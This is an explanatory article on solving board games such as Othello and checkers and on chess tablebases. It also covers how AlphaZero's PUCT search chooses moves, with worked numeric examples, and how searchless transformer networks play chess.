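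To check the predictions, Takizawa used Edax to find the exact results of positions with 36 empty squares by searching to the end of the game. Whenever an exact result contradicted an estimate, the algorithm chose more positions to solve, until every prediction was settled. All 2,587 predictions were correct. The proof required solving about 1.5 billion of these positions, and Edax searched about 1.5×10¹⁸ positions in total. A member of the TalkChess discussion measured Edax at 708 million positions per second on a 16-core desktop. At that speed, one such machine would have needed almost 70 years.

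Less than half of that work went into close positions. Much of it went into positions where one player already had a clear advantage according to the estimates, and some of these took a long time to solve. Takizawa suspects that Edax's estimates are unreliable for positions that rarely occur in real games. Skipping positions that looked won would have saved a lot of time, but the result would not have been a proof.

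| Game | Year | Positions in the game | Positions solved or searched | Type of solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine Men's Morris | 1993 | 10¹⁰ | all | strong |
| Awari | 2002 | 9×10¹¹ | all | strong |
| Pentago | 2014 | 3×10¹⁵ | all | strong |
| Checkers | 2007 | 5×10²⁰ | about 10¹⁴ | weak |
| Othello | 2023 | about 10²⁸ | about 1.5×10¹⁸ | weak |

Considine lists these games among those solved by working out the outcomes of a large set of intermediate or final positions and then searching from the start. Considine's own method compresses a whole set of positions into a single object, so a program can work out the moves for the set without listing its members. In Breakthrough, a game in which pieces race across the board, a set of *n* positions took only about n^0.5 to n^0.7 units of space. The gains for chess were smaller.

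### Chess from the other end

Chess has exact solutions too, but only for positions with few pieces. Ken Thompson and others built databases of these positions, called tablebases, by retrograde analysis, which works backwards from checkmate. In each pass, the program marks a position as won if some move leaves the opponent in a lost position, and as lost if every move leaves the opponent in a won position. When a pass adds no new marks, the unmarked positions are draws.

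Building a tablebase takes one pass for each ply of its longest win. According to *Can we solve chess one day* (2010), a post on the computer scientist Richard Lipton's blog, one combination of pieces took 1,034 passes and months of computing because its longest win takes 517 moves. The post adds that nobody knows how to find the result of a single position with much less work than building the table. In a long endgame win, the kings can move all over the board, so even one line passes through a large part of the table.

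Tablebases now cover all positions with up to seven pieces, counting the kings, except for trivial cases. In *7-piece Syzygy tablebases are complete*, revoof reports that Bojun Guo and Ronald de Man made the first free seven-piece set. Engines look up results in these tables when their search reaches a position with few enough pieces, and researchers can use the tables to check an engine's moves.

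There are about 4.2×10¹⁴ legal positions with seven pieces and 3.8×10¹⁶ with eight. A full set for eight pieces does not exist yet, but in 2025 Marc Bourzutschky and the free chess site Lichess published part of one, described in Lichess' *Op1*. It covers positions where a white pawn and a black pawn face each other on the same file, so that neither can promote until something captures. Only a capture can separate the two pawns, and every capture leads to a seven-piece position whose result is already available. Bourzutschky and Lichess could therefore calculate these positions without calculating all the others. They left out positions where one side has only a pawn besides its king. The set takes up 63 TiB and contains only 1.3% of the eight-piece positions, but about half of the eight-piece endings in practical games are of this type.

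In May 2026, de Man's *disk-based 8-piece TB generator* presented a program that can in principle make all 2,520 eight-piece tables on ordinary hardware. He expected them to take up between 1.5 and 2 petabytes. He had made two so far, including one for four knights against two rooks, which took 5 hours and 40 minutes. He estimated that the largest tables would take about two weeks each without pawns and a month each with one pawn. He did not expect the full set before the end of 2030, mainly because somebody would have to store it.

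That is still very far from the starting position. The checkers database contains about one in 13 million of all checkers positions. The seven-piece chess tables contain roughly one in 10³⁰ of all chess positions, and a complete eight-piece set would contain only about one in 10²⁸.

### Would the square root of the positions be enough?

Alpha-beta can cut the number of lines to roughly its square root, and people often assume the same holds for positions. The square root of 4.8×10⁴⁴ is about 2×10²². In the TalkChess discussion, Stockfish examined 46 million chess positions per second on the same 16-core desktop. A million such machines would get through 2×10²² positions in about 15 years, so if the assumption were true, anyone willing to spend enough money could solve chess.

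In *Chess will never be solved, here's why*, a Chess.com thread, a user called tygxc started from 10³⁷ positions, cut them to 10³⁴ by leaving out those that seemed irrelevant, and took the square root to get 10¹⁷ positions to search. Edax searched more than ten times as many for Othello, a game with far fewer positions than chess.

Another user, Elroch, correctly objected that the square root applies to the number of possible games, and only if no two lines ever reach the same position. Fixing one side's moves halves the exponent in the tree because every line is separate. For positions, the square root would be about right if the arrangement of White's pieces depended only on the arrangement of Black's, because the proof would then contain one position for each Black arrangement. But White's arrangement also depends on the earlier moves, so the same Black arrangement occurs with many different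 White ones.

Schaeffer and colleagues say that checkers has roughly the square root of the number of positions in chess. This square root is about the relative sizes of the two games, not the length of a proof.

The solved games suggest a larger number. Checkers has 5×10²⁰ positions, and solving it took about 10¹⁴, which is the total raised to the power of 0.68. Othello has about 10²⁸ positions, and solving it took 1.5×10¹⁸, a power of 0.65. With the same powers, solving chess would require 10²⁹ to 10³⁰ positions, and the million desktops would need at least 70 million years.

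This extrapolation is crude because it rests on two games that are very different from chess. Checkers forces captures and Othello fills the board, so both games move steadily towards an end, while chess players can shuffle their pieces for a long time. The Othello figure is also uncertain. The participant who measured Edax's speed guessed that Othello really has about 10²⁴ positions, because the usual count includes many that cannot arise. That would raise Othello's power to 0.76 and the estimate for chess to about 10³⁴. The estimate could also be too high, because most legal chess positions need several promotions and a good solution might avoid most of those positions. The true figure could be well above or below 10³⁰, but nothing in the solved games supports an estimate as low as 10²².

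### What learned networks can do for a proof

A solver saves time if it tries the right moves early, and neural networks trained by self-play are good at suggesting moves. Wu, Guei and colleagues (2023), in *Game Solving with Online Fine-Tuning*, used such a network to solve openings in 7×7 Killall-Go. In this version of Go, Black starts with two stones and wins by capturing all of White's stones, while White wins by keeping any alive.

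Their network predicted, on a logarithmic scale, how many positions the solver would have to examine to complete a proof. This is more useful than predicting only the winner, which does not favor a quick win over a slow one. A managing program built the top of the tree and used the network to choose where to search next. When the predicted number for a position was low enough, the manager sent the position to a worker program, which tried to search it to the end of the game and reported a win, a loss or no result. Positions without a result went back to the manager for further expansion.

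A proof must answer bad moves as well as good ones. Networks that learn from games between strong players are trained on few positions that follow a bad move, so their predictions there are unreliable. Wu and colleagues mention earlier work in which a network's evaluation became wrong after somebody added two meaningless stones to a position. They therefore kept training the network while the proof was running, on positions that the solver had just solved or was about to work on. The network could become less accurate on earlier parts of the proof, because the solver no longer needed it there. On 16 difficult openings, the solver examined 21.69% as many positions as the same solver with a fixed network and took 23.54% of the time. The savings were larger for harder openings.

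The network's predictions affected only the order of the search. If a predicted move for White was bad, the search took longer because the solver had to try another. A position counted as solved only when the search had reached finished games or other solved positions. If predictions had counted as results, a single error could have made the whole proof wrong.

The checkers project had used Chinook's scores in a similar way. The manager first treated every score above a threshold as a win and built an outline of the proof on that assumption. It then raised the threshold step by step until only proven results remained.

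Better networks will reduce the computation needed for proofs. But even a network that never made a mistake could not get below the 10⁶² lines that the Knuth–Moore formula gives for chess, because the formula already assumes that the program always tries the best move first. Any further reduction has to come from merging repeated positions, from tablebases or from some structure in the game itself.

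### What complexity theory proves

No algorithm can solve chess or Go on boards of every size without exponential work. Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved in 1981 that chess on an n×n board, with more pieces on larger boards, is EXPTIME-complete. John Michael Robson proved the same in 1983 for Go with the simple ko rule, which Japanese rules use. EXPTIME is the class of problems that a computer can solve in at most exponential time, meaning 2 to the power of some polynomial in the size of the problem. A complete problem is one of the hardest in its class, because a computer can quickly translate every other problem in the class into it.

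No fast algorithm for n×n chess exists, because it would also quickly solve problems in EXPTIME that provably require exponential time. This bound is unconditional, so it does not depend on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that the logic problem 3-SAT needs exponential time. The New York Times reported in *How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer science* (2026) that OpenAI's AI refuted that conjecture in October 2026.

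The theorem is about how the work grows with the size of the board, so it has no consequence for a board of one fixed size. The 8×8 board has a fixed number of positions, and in complexity theory a table of all of them counts as a fast algorithm, even if nobody can build it. Solving chess from the usual starting position might take a proof of a thousand steps or of 10³⁰, and the theorem is compatible with both.

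It also leaves out the fifty-move rule. If the rules limit the number of moves between captures and pawn moves even on larger boards, the length of a game grows only polynomially with the size of the board. A program can then find the result of perfect play with little memory by following one line at a time. In *Is there any project coming to solve chess?*, de Man pointed out that a 16-bit computer with a few hundred kilobytes of memory could do this for ordinary chess, given unlimited time.

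## How does AlphaZero choose which moves to examine?

AlphaZero looks for a good move without examining every reply, as a proof would have to. It searches a small part of the game tree, adding one position at a time. It chooses each addition with a formula called PUCT, which weighs what the search has found so far against the moves that a neural network suggests. This is a form of Monte Carlo tree search, or MCTS. The name comes from older Go programs, which judged a position by playing thousands of random games from it. AlphaZero uses the network's estimate instead.

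AlphaGo had two kinds of network, a policy network that selected moves and a value network that evaluated positions (Silver, 2016). DeepMind (2017) merged the two in AlphaGo Zero, AlphaGo's successor, and AlphaZero kept this design. For any position, AlphaZero's network gives every legal move a probability, called the move's prior, and estimates the game's result from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win.

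*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes a chess network that receives the last eight positions, the castling rights, the repetition count and the number of moves without a capture or pawn move. The network returns probabilities for 4,672 conceivable moves, and the program sets those of illegal moves to zero and rescales the rest.

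### One simulation

AlphaZero's search keeps three numbers for each move in the tree, as AlphaGo Zero's did before it (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*). For a move *a* in a position *s*, P(s,a) is the prior, N(s,a) is the number of simulations that have gone through the move, and Q(s,a) is the average value those simulations returned. Each simulation has four steps.

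The first is selection. Starting from the current position, the program scores every legal move with

Q(s,a) + c · P(s,a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s,a))

and follows the move with the highest score. It does the same in the next position, for the other player, and continues until it reaches a position that is not yet in the tree.

In the second step, expansion, the program adds this new position, called a leaf, to the tree. In the third, evaluation, the network processes the leaf once and outputs priors for its moves and a value for the position. If the game is over at the leaf, the program uses the actual result instead.

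The last step is backup. The program goes back along the path to the position where the search began, adds one visit to each move on it and includes the new value in each move's average. The sign of the value flips at every ply, as in the minimax formula.

In the formula, Q(s,a) favors moves that have done well so far. The rest is a bonus that is larger for moves with a high prior and shrinks as a move collects visits. N(s) is the total number of visits to the position, so √N(s) slowly raises the bonus of every move that the search is not visiting. The constant c balances the two parts. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (Braun, 2026) uses 1.5.

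When the program runs out of simulations or time, it plays the move with the most visits. Choosing the move with the highest average value would be riskier, because that average may come from only one or two lucky evaluations.

### Three moves, one hundred simulations

Braun describes a typical case in which the network favors a move that wins a pawn, but the search finds a dangerous reply and shifts its visits to a safer move. The following example illustrates this with invented numbers.

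White has three moves, A, B and C, to which the network gives priors of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Move A wins a pawn, and the first simulation through it returns +0.2 for White. Every later simulation through A includes Black's strong reply and returns −0.4. Every simulation through B returns +0.2, and every simulation through C returns 0. The constant c is 1.5, unvisited moves have an average of 0, and N(s) starts at 1 because it includes the visit that added the position to the tree.

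| Simulation | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Move followed | Value returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.15 | A | +0.2 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.21 | A | −0.4 |
| 3 | 0.42 | 0.78 | 0.26 | B | +0.2 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.30 | B | +0.2 |
| 5 | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.34 | A | −0.4 |
| 6 | 0.35 | 0.57 | 0.37 | B | +0.2 |
| 7 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.40 | B | +0.2 |
| 8 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.42 | B | +0.2 |
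| 9 | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.45 | A | −0.4 |
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.47 | C | 0 |

In the first simulation, no move has been evaluated yet, so the search chooses A, which has by far the highest prior. The second simulation finds Black's reply, and A's average drops from +0.2 to −0.1. The third goes to B. In the fifth, the search returns to A because B's bonus has shrunk while A's has grown, but the result is bad again. C is first visited in the tenth simulation. Its average of 0 is higher than A's by then, but its low prior has kept its bonus small.

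| Simulations so far | Visits to A | Visits to B | Visits to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| 10 | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| 20 | 6 | 13 | 1 |
| 50 | 10 | 37 | 3 |
| 100 | 14 | 81 | 5 |

After five simulations the engine would still play A, the network's first choice. After ten it would play B, and after a hundred B has 81% of the visits.

The same thing happens in real games. *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues) shows snapshots of AlphaZero's search of a position from a game against Stockfish, taken after 100 simulations and at each tenfold increase up to a million. AlphaZero examined pushing a pawn to c6 but eventually pushed one to d5.

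### Fewer moves and shorter lines

The policy narrows the tree by directing most simulations to a few moves in each position. The value makes it shallower by letting the program judge a position without playing the game out to the end.

In 2017, AlphaZero searched about 4.8 million positions in a minute. If it examined 35 moves in every position, it could complete only four plies, since 35⁴ is about 1.5 million and 35⁵ is more than 50 million. If it examined three moves in every position, it could complete 13 plies, since 3¹³ is about 1.6 million. Its actual search is much less even, going many plies deep along the lines that look best and only a ply or two deep elsewhere.

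Both ways of reducing the search depend on the network's estimates. If the policy gives a good move a very low prior, the search may not examine it in time, and if the value is wrong, the search can favour moves that lead to a bad position. More simulations can correct some of these errors, and a later section covers whether they always do.

### Soft pruning and hard pruning

AlphaZero's policy keeps every legal move available but delays visits to moves with low priors, which is often called soft pruning. In the example above, if C had a prior of 0.01 instead of 0.1, it would get its first visit after about 240 simulations. With a prior of 0.001, its first visit would come after about 18,000. AlphaZero used 800 simulations per move in training, so it would not have examined such a move then, but it would have done so within the first second of a tournament search.

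The search also keeps visiting bad moves. *Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies* (Frankston and Howard, 2026) applies the formula to two slot machines. One pays +1 with probability 0.6 and the other with probability 0.4, and both pay −1 otherwise. The worse machine's share of the plays shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of simulations, so the number of times the search plays it grows roughly like √N.

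Alpha-beta pruning never changes the result of a search, but Stockfish and similar engines also skip some moves outright by rules of thumb, a practice known as hard pruning. Silver and colleagues list several rules that the 2016 version of Stockfish used.

In null-move pruning, the engine lets the side to move pass and searches the resulting position. If that side is still doing so well that the opponent would have avoided the position, the engine skips the rest of the branch, on the assumption that a real move would be at least as good. This fails in zugzwang, where passing would be better than any legal move, so the engine turns the rule off in positions where zugzwang seems likely. Futility pruning skips a move if even the largest plausible gain from it would not raise the evaluation enough to matter. With late-move reductions, which are closer to soft pruning, the engine searches moves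 late in its ordering to a smaller depth.

These rules can cut a winning move if it looks bad for the first few plies. The engine partly guards against this by searching the same position repeatedly, a little deeper each time, so a move it skipped at one depth may get a full search at the next. The repeated searches also help with move ordering, since the best moves from a shallow search are good ones to try first in a deeper search.

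### Averaging instead of minimax

Alpha-beta engines combine the values of the leaves by minimax, while AlphaZero averages them over all simulations. This average approaches the minimax value only because the visits concentrate on the strongest replies.

Silver and colleagues argued in 2017 that averaging evaluations suits neural networks, which can make large errors in unexpected places. Suppose Black has three replies whose true value is 0, and the network estimates them at +0.1, −0.3 and +0.1 from White's side. Minimax uses the lowest estimate, so it passes −0.3, the largest error, up the tree. If the search visits each reply equally often, the average is about −0.03.

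However, averages respond slowly to bad evaluations. In the example with three moves, A is worth −0.4, but after fourteen visits its average is still −0.36 because of the one good evaluation at the start. In a deeper tree, the search has to visit a single refutation many times before it outweighs the earlier good results.

The argument was a plausible explanation for why alpha-beta engines with neural networks had been weak until then. But the weakness was not fundamental, since Stockfish now combines alpha-beta search with a neural network and dominates engine tournaments.

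### Learning from its own searches

AlphaZero's network starts with random weights and learns only from games that the program plays against itself. For each move of a training game, the program runs 800 simulations. It then picks a move at random in proportion to the visit counts, so a move with 81% of the visits has an 81% chance of being played.

For each position, the program records the shares of the visits, written π, and the final result of the game, written z, which is +1, 0 or −1. Training adjusts the network to reduce

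(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + a small penalty on large weights,

where v is the network's value for the position and p(a) is its prior for move *a*. The first term is small when the network predicts the result correctly, and the second when the priors match the visit shares. The penalty discourages the network from fitting the training positions too closely.

In the example, the priors were 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the search ended with shares of 0.14, 0.81 and 0.05, so the second term is 1.16. If the network's priors matched the search's shares exactly, the term would fall to its minimum of 0.60. If the network's value for the position was 0.1 and White went on to win, the first term is 0.81.

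The network therefore learns from the search, which usually chooses better moves than the raw policy because it has examined the consequences. After training, the network can immediately suggest moves that the search took 100 simulations to find. The next search in a similar position starts with B as the favorite, so it can spend its visits on what happens after B. This produces better shares for the network to learn from, and the cycle repeats.

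At the start of training, the network's estimates are worthless and only the results of finished games are reliable. The value output can learn first about positions near the end of a game, where the result follows most directly from the position. Later searches that reach those positions then give useful values to earlier ones. This resembles backward induction, but it is approximate and covers only the kinds of positions that occur in the program's own games.

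The program also needs to try moves that the network currently considers bad, or it might never find out that some of them are good. AlphaZero therefore adds random noise to the priors at the starting position of each search. In games with more legal moves, each move gets less noise on average.

Silver and colleagues trained the chess network for 9 hours on 44 million games, with 5,000 of Google's specialized processors playing the games and 64 more training the network. After about four hours, it overtook Stockfish in games played at one second per move. In AlphaGo Zero, a new version of the network took over playing the training games only if it won at least 55% of its games in a match against the current version. AlphaZero had no such test and always used the latest weights.

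Training now takes much less computing power. Braun trained a chess network from random weights in 2.5 days on a single machine with eight graphics processors. The program played 3.25 million games and ran about 100 billion simulations, with the number of simulations per move rising from 300 to 800 during training. Braun argues that very short searches mostly repeat what the network already suggests, while very long ones require too much computation for each training position. About half the games started after a few random opening moves. The rest started from stored positions that still had interesting alternatives to explore, so the program did not keep repeating the same openings.

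### How much of chess AlphaZero sees

In 2017, Silver and colleagues reported that AlphaZero searched 80,000 chess positions per second, while Stockfish searched 70 million. In a 100-game match between the two engines at one minute per move, AlphaZero won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none.

AlphaZero searched 80,000 positions per second, so it examined 4.8 million in the minute it had for each move. There are about 4.8×10⁴⁴ legal chess positions, so this was about one in 10³⁸ of them. Stockfish examined about 4.2 billion positions in the same time, or roughly one in 10³⁵. AlphaZero won the match even though it examined far fewer positions.

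The 2018 journal article by the same group gives slightly different speeds, 60,000 positions per second for AlphaZero and 60 million for Stockfish. It reports a longer match at slower time controls, in which AlphaZero won 155 of 1,000 games and lost 6. AlphaZero still won when it had only a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time and so examined about one ten-thousandth as many positions.

These speeds are now out of date. Stockfish 18 can search more than 500 million positions per second on the most powerful hardware, according to its release notes. At that speed, it would search about one in 10³⁴ of the legal positions in a minute.

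### Stockfish's learned evaluation

In the 2017 match, Stockfish judged positions with a formula that its developers had written and tuned over many years, based on features such as material, pawn structure and king safety. In August 2020, Stockfish added a small neural network called NNUE ("efficiently updatable neural network"), a type that the computer scientist Yu Nasu had developed for shogi programs. A chess move changes only one or two pieces, so the program can update most of the network's first calculation instead of redoing it. This makes the network fast enough to evaluate millions of positions per second on ordinary processors.

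NNUE estimates the value of a position but does not suggest moves. Stockfish has no policy network, so it still depends on its ordering and pruning rules to decide which moves to examine. AlphaZero uses a larger network than Stockfish but evaluates fewer positions.

The two approaches have also become more similar in how they learn. The developers trained Stockfish 18's networks on more than 100 billion positions with evaluations from Leela Chess Zero. For version 19, they used hundreds of billions of positions, all rescored by a strong Leela network. Stockfish's small network has therefore learned much of its chess from a larger network that learned by self-play.

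Version 19 also shows the limits of trading accuracy for speed. Since version 16.1, Stockfish had used a second, even smaller network in some positions. The developers removed it because it played poorly in some of them, and the engine became stronger in those positions.

### Why counting visits works

DeepMind's researchers wrote the PUCT formula by hand, loosely following earlier work on slot-machine problems. Grill, Altché and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization*, explained why it works so well. They showed that the search's visit shares come close to the solution of a simple problem. Out of all the ways to divide the visits among the moves, find the one with the highest

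(average value of the moves) − λ · (distance from the priors).

Without the second part, the best choice would be to give every visit to the move with the highest average so far. But an average based on only a few visits is unreliable, and the penalty for moving away from the priors keeps the search from relying on it too heavily. Mathematicians call this regularization. The penalty's weight, λ, shrinks roughly as 1/√N, so the priors dominate at first and the search results matter more as visits accumulate.

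Grill and colleagues define the distance as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. In the direction they use, the penalty grows without limit as the share of any move with a positive prior approaches zero. The ideal division therefore gives every such move some share, which makes it a form of soft pruning.

The approximation is close in the example with three moves. After 100 simulations, the ideal shares given the averages found so far are 14.7% for A, 79.5% for B and 5.8% for C, and the search's actual shares are 14%, 81% and 5%. With 1,000 simulations, the ideal share of B rises to about 93%.

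Each simulation moves the visit shares towards the ideal division, because PUCT always chooses the move for which a little more of the visits would improve the total the most. Frankston and Howard describe the ideal division in another way, as the one that gives every move the same PUCT score. If one move's score is higher than the others', the search visits that move, which lowers its bonus until the scores are level again. After 100 simulations in the example, the scores of A, B and C are 0.246, 0.255 and 0.251.

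The approximation is poor when there are few simulations for each legal move. Grill and colleagues proved that if the ideal shares stay fixed during the search, no move's share can differ from its ideal share by more than (m − 1)/(m + N), where m is the number of legal moves and N is the number of simulations. With 35 legal moves, the limit is about 4 percentage points after 800 simulations, but 40 points after only 50.

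AlphaZero's use of visit shares has three drawbacks. If the search finds a very good move late, that move needs many more visits before its share reflects its value. With few simulations, the shares are coarse; five simulations, for example, allow only multiples of 1/5. Training also cannot raise the prior of a move that received no visits, even if it is the best move.

Grill and colleagues modified MuZero to use the exact solution in place of the visit shares. MuZero is a successor to AlphaZero that learns a model of the game instead of being given the rules. In the video game Ms. Pac-Man, the new version did much better than the original with 5 simulations per move, but the two reached similar scores with about 24 or more. The researchers tested the method on video games and simulated robots, not on chess or Go.

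### Searches with only a few simulations

Danihelka, Guez and colleagues (2022), in *Policy Improvement by Planning with Gumbel*, went further and redesigned the search so that even two simulations are useful. They start from an example in which a short search makes play worse. Three moves have priors of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and only the third is good, with a value of 1 against 0 for the others. A player who picks moves at random according to the priors gets 0.2 on average. A search with two simulations that examines the two moves with the highest priors and plays the better one always gets 0. Training the network on such a search would teach it to avoid the good move.

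Gumbel AlphaZero, a new version of AlphaZero, adds a random number from the Gumbel distribution to the logarithm of each move's prior and examines the moves with the highest totals. Taking moves in order of their totals, highest first, is equivalent to picking them one at a time at random according to their priors, without repeats.

After examining these moves, the program adds to each total an amount that increases with the value it found, and plays the move with the highest new total. If this differs from the move it would have picked from the priors alone, it must have a higher value, because nothing else in the totals has changed. So the search can't lead to a worse move than the priors alone, as long as the values are correct. In the example, the program examines two moves, and the good move is one of them about 49% of the time. If the program chooses between those two by value, the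 average result rises from 0.2 to 0.49.

With more simulations, the program has to divide them among the moves it picked. At the position where the search starts, Danihelka and colleagues do this with a method called sequential halving instead of PUCT. PUCT tries to send every simulation through a good move, but at that position only the move the program finally plays matters. Sequential halving splits the simulations evenly into rounds. In each round, the program divides the simulations equally among the remaining moves and then drops the worse half. With 200 simulations and 16 moves, there are four rounds of 50 simulations, and the moves that survive get about 3, 6, 12 and 25 visits in successive rounds.

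In tests on a 9×9 Go board, the standard version of MuZero failed to learn when it trained with 16 or fewer simulations per move, while the Gumbel version learned reliably with two. In chess and on the full Go board, with 400 simulations per move, the Gumbel search was at least as good as the standard one. Its advantage is mainly in training with few simulations, because the standard search already works well with many.

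The exact solution from Grill and colleagues also makes a much faster search possible. Each PUCT simulation depends on the results of earlier ones, so the program has to wait for the network after nearly every position, but graphics processors are far more efficient when they evaluate many positions together. Braun's program avoids this problem by running many games at once, which helps in training but not when an engine has to choose one move in one game.

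Frankston and Howard's method, RMCTS, sets the whole search tree in advance. The program divides each position's simulations among its moves in proportion to their priors, so the network can evaluate all the positions at the same depth together. The program then works backwards from the leaves. At each position, it uses the values below to calculate the ideal division of simulations, then uses that division to compute the position's own value. A strong reply therefore gets more weight than its prior alone would give it, even though the values don't affect which positions the program examines.

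For a single position, RMCTS was often more than 40 times as fast as the standard search. It is slightly weaker for the same number of simulations, because it cannot give extra simulations to a move that turns out well. In 64 games of Othello with 256 simulations per move for each side, it lost by an average of 4 discs. With 512 simulations against 256, it won by an average of 7.2 discs and took 178 milliseconds per game, compared with 2.3 seconds for the standard search. Networks trained with RMCTS reached the same quality in about a third of the time. Frankston and Howard tested it on Connect Four, Othello and the pencil game Dots and Boxes, all of which have far fewer positions than chess or Go.

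## How much strength comes from search, and can a network play without it?

An AlphaZero-style engine can play without search by running its network once on the current position and choosing the move with the highest prior probability. Comparing its strength with and without search shows how much the search adds.

### The same network with and without search

In Go, search makes a very large difference. DeepMind trained its biggest version of AlphaGo Zero for about 40 days on 29 million games of self-play. Silver and colleagues then rated it with and without search in an internal tournament that included older Go programs. With five seconds of search per move it reached 5,185 Elo, while the raw network reached 3,055. Under the Elo formula, this gap of 2,130 points gives the raw network an expected score of about five in a million against the version that searches. That figure is extrapolated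 through the programs rated in between, because measuring it directly would take too many games. The raw network was still strong, rated only 89 points below the version of AlphaGo that used search to beat the European champion Fan Hui in 2015.

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) made a similar comparison for chess in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*. They rated 11 players in one pool, with 400 games between each pair. The pool included three forms each of AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero.

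| Engine | Move with the highest prior | Best value after one ply | 400 simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1,777 | 1,992 | 2,470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2,292 | 2,418 | 2,858 |

For the middle column, the program used the value network to evaluate the position after each legal move, then played the move with the best result. This is already a one-ply search and takes about 30 evaluations instead of one. Compared with the raw policy, 400 simulations added 693 points to AlphaZero and 566 to Leela. But Leela's policy alone came within 178 points of AlphaZero with search, so a better network can make up for a lot of searching.

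The gains shrink as the search gets longer. Braun tested his self-play chess network against Stockfish 13, which could examine only a fixed number of positions per move.

| Simulations per move | Elo | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1,658 | |
| 100 | 2,456 | 798 |
| 1,000 | 2,925 | 469 |
| 10,000 | 3,114 | 189 |
| 100,000 | 3,251 | 137 |

Each rating comes from 100 games and is fairly rough. At 1,000 simulations, a match against a weaker setting of Stockfish gave a rating of 2,823 instead of 2,925. Part of the decline may also come from running simulations in parallel. At the two largest budgets, Braun's program ran 4 and 16 simulations at once, respectively, and chose each one's path without the results of the others. Draws also contribute, because each one pulls the score towards one half and the ratings closer together. They made up 24 of the 100 games in the first match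 and 56 in the last.

### Searchless chess

Ruoss and colleagues also trained a transformer, the type of network behind language models, specifically to play without a tree search. It had 270 million parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. They ran Stockfish 16 for 50 milliseconds on every legal move in every position from 10 million human games on Lichess. This produced 15.3 billion labelled moves and would have taken a single machine 8,864 days. The network learned to predict Stockfish's estimate of the winning chances after a move. To play, the program runs the network on each legal move and picks the one with the highest prediction.

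In blitz games on Lichess, which last a few minutes, the network earned a rating of 2,895 against humans, which Ruoss and colleagues called grandmaster level. Against other programs there, it earned only 2,299. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that the ratings differ because humans resign lost positions that programs play on, humans and programs rarely play each other, and programs punish tactical mistakes more reliably.

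The network also had help from Stockfish in overwhelmingly won positions, where it tended to switch between winning plans without finishing the game. When its top five moves all had predicted winning chances above 99%, the program checked this with Stockfish and let Stockfish choose among them.

The Stockfish setting that labelled the network's training data rated 2,711 in the tournament pool, 412 points above the network. Larger networks played better, but the gains shrank with size. Going from 9 to 136 million parameters added 234 points, and doubling that to 270 million added 40.

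Newer networks are stronger and need much less computation. In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) trained a network of 191 million parameters on games that Leela had played against itself, searching 600 positions per move. The network's design lets it learn which squares are connected by the ways pieces move. They again fixed the older transformer's rating at 2,299 and played 200 games between each pair of players. The new network reached 2,374 with a single pass and 2,466 when the program compared the values of all legal moves. The single pass needed about one fifty-sixth of the older network's computation per move.

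The same network added more than 100 Elo to the full Leela engine with search. Engine lists rate the full engine far higher than any of these players. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) gives Leela a rating of 3,444 on one such list in April 2026. The difference between 3,444 and 2,374 does not measure the value of search, because the two ratings come from different pools of players.

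Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, tried to improve this network's play without search. It had been trained to reproduce the visit shares of a search, which are useful to a program that will search again but only a rough guide to the single best move. Its training positions also came from games played with search, and a weaker player reaches different positions. They therefore let the network play itself without search and trained it on the results for about two thousand steps.

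The new version of the network solved 94.9% of tactical puzzles, up from 93.9%, while its playing strength stayed level or improved slightly. The gains came mostly from puzzles that the original network had narrowly failed. In 71% of the original's failures, the winning move had the second-highest probability. A version trained only on puzzles improved the most at puzzles but lost about 260 Elo in games, so puzzle scores are a poor substitute for games when judging how well a network plays without search.

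Miłosz and colleagues avoid the word "grandmaster" for these networks. The evidence from games against humans consists of online blitz and a five-game exhibition. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) reports the exhibition, in which a Leela network won all five games against one player rated above 2,100. Nobody has tested a searchless network in long games at classical time controls.

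Online ratings for the same type of network vary. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) report in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* that an older Leela network was rated over 2,600 on Lichess without search. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) ran the same type of network there for *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, and it was rated 2,099 in blitz and 2,306 in the even faster bullet games. Their program chose its first five moves at random in proportion to the network's priors, which may have lowered its ratings.

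### Trading search for training

These networks do not search during a game, but they learned from programs that do. Ruoss and colleagues trained their transformer on labels from Stockfish's searches, and Monroe and colleagues trained their network on data from Leela's searches.

Jones (2021) measured how far training can substitute for search in AlphaZero-style programs that played Hex on small boards. With ten times as much computation in training, a program needed about a fifteenth as much computation per move to play equally well. If that rate held over a long range, cutting the computation per move by a factor of 800 would take about 300 times as much training. This can be a good trade, because developers train the network once, while the engine searches at every move.

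Jones also found that strength rose by about 500 Elo for each tenfold increase in compute until the programs reached perfect play. At that rate, doubling the compute adds about 150 points, which gives an expected score of 0.70 against the weaker program. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) notes that the rate was the same on every board size Jones tested. In Braun's chess results, however, the gain from each tenfold increase in search kept falling. One likely reason for the difference is that Hex, unlike chess, has no draws.

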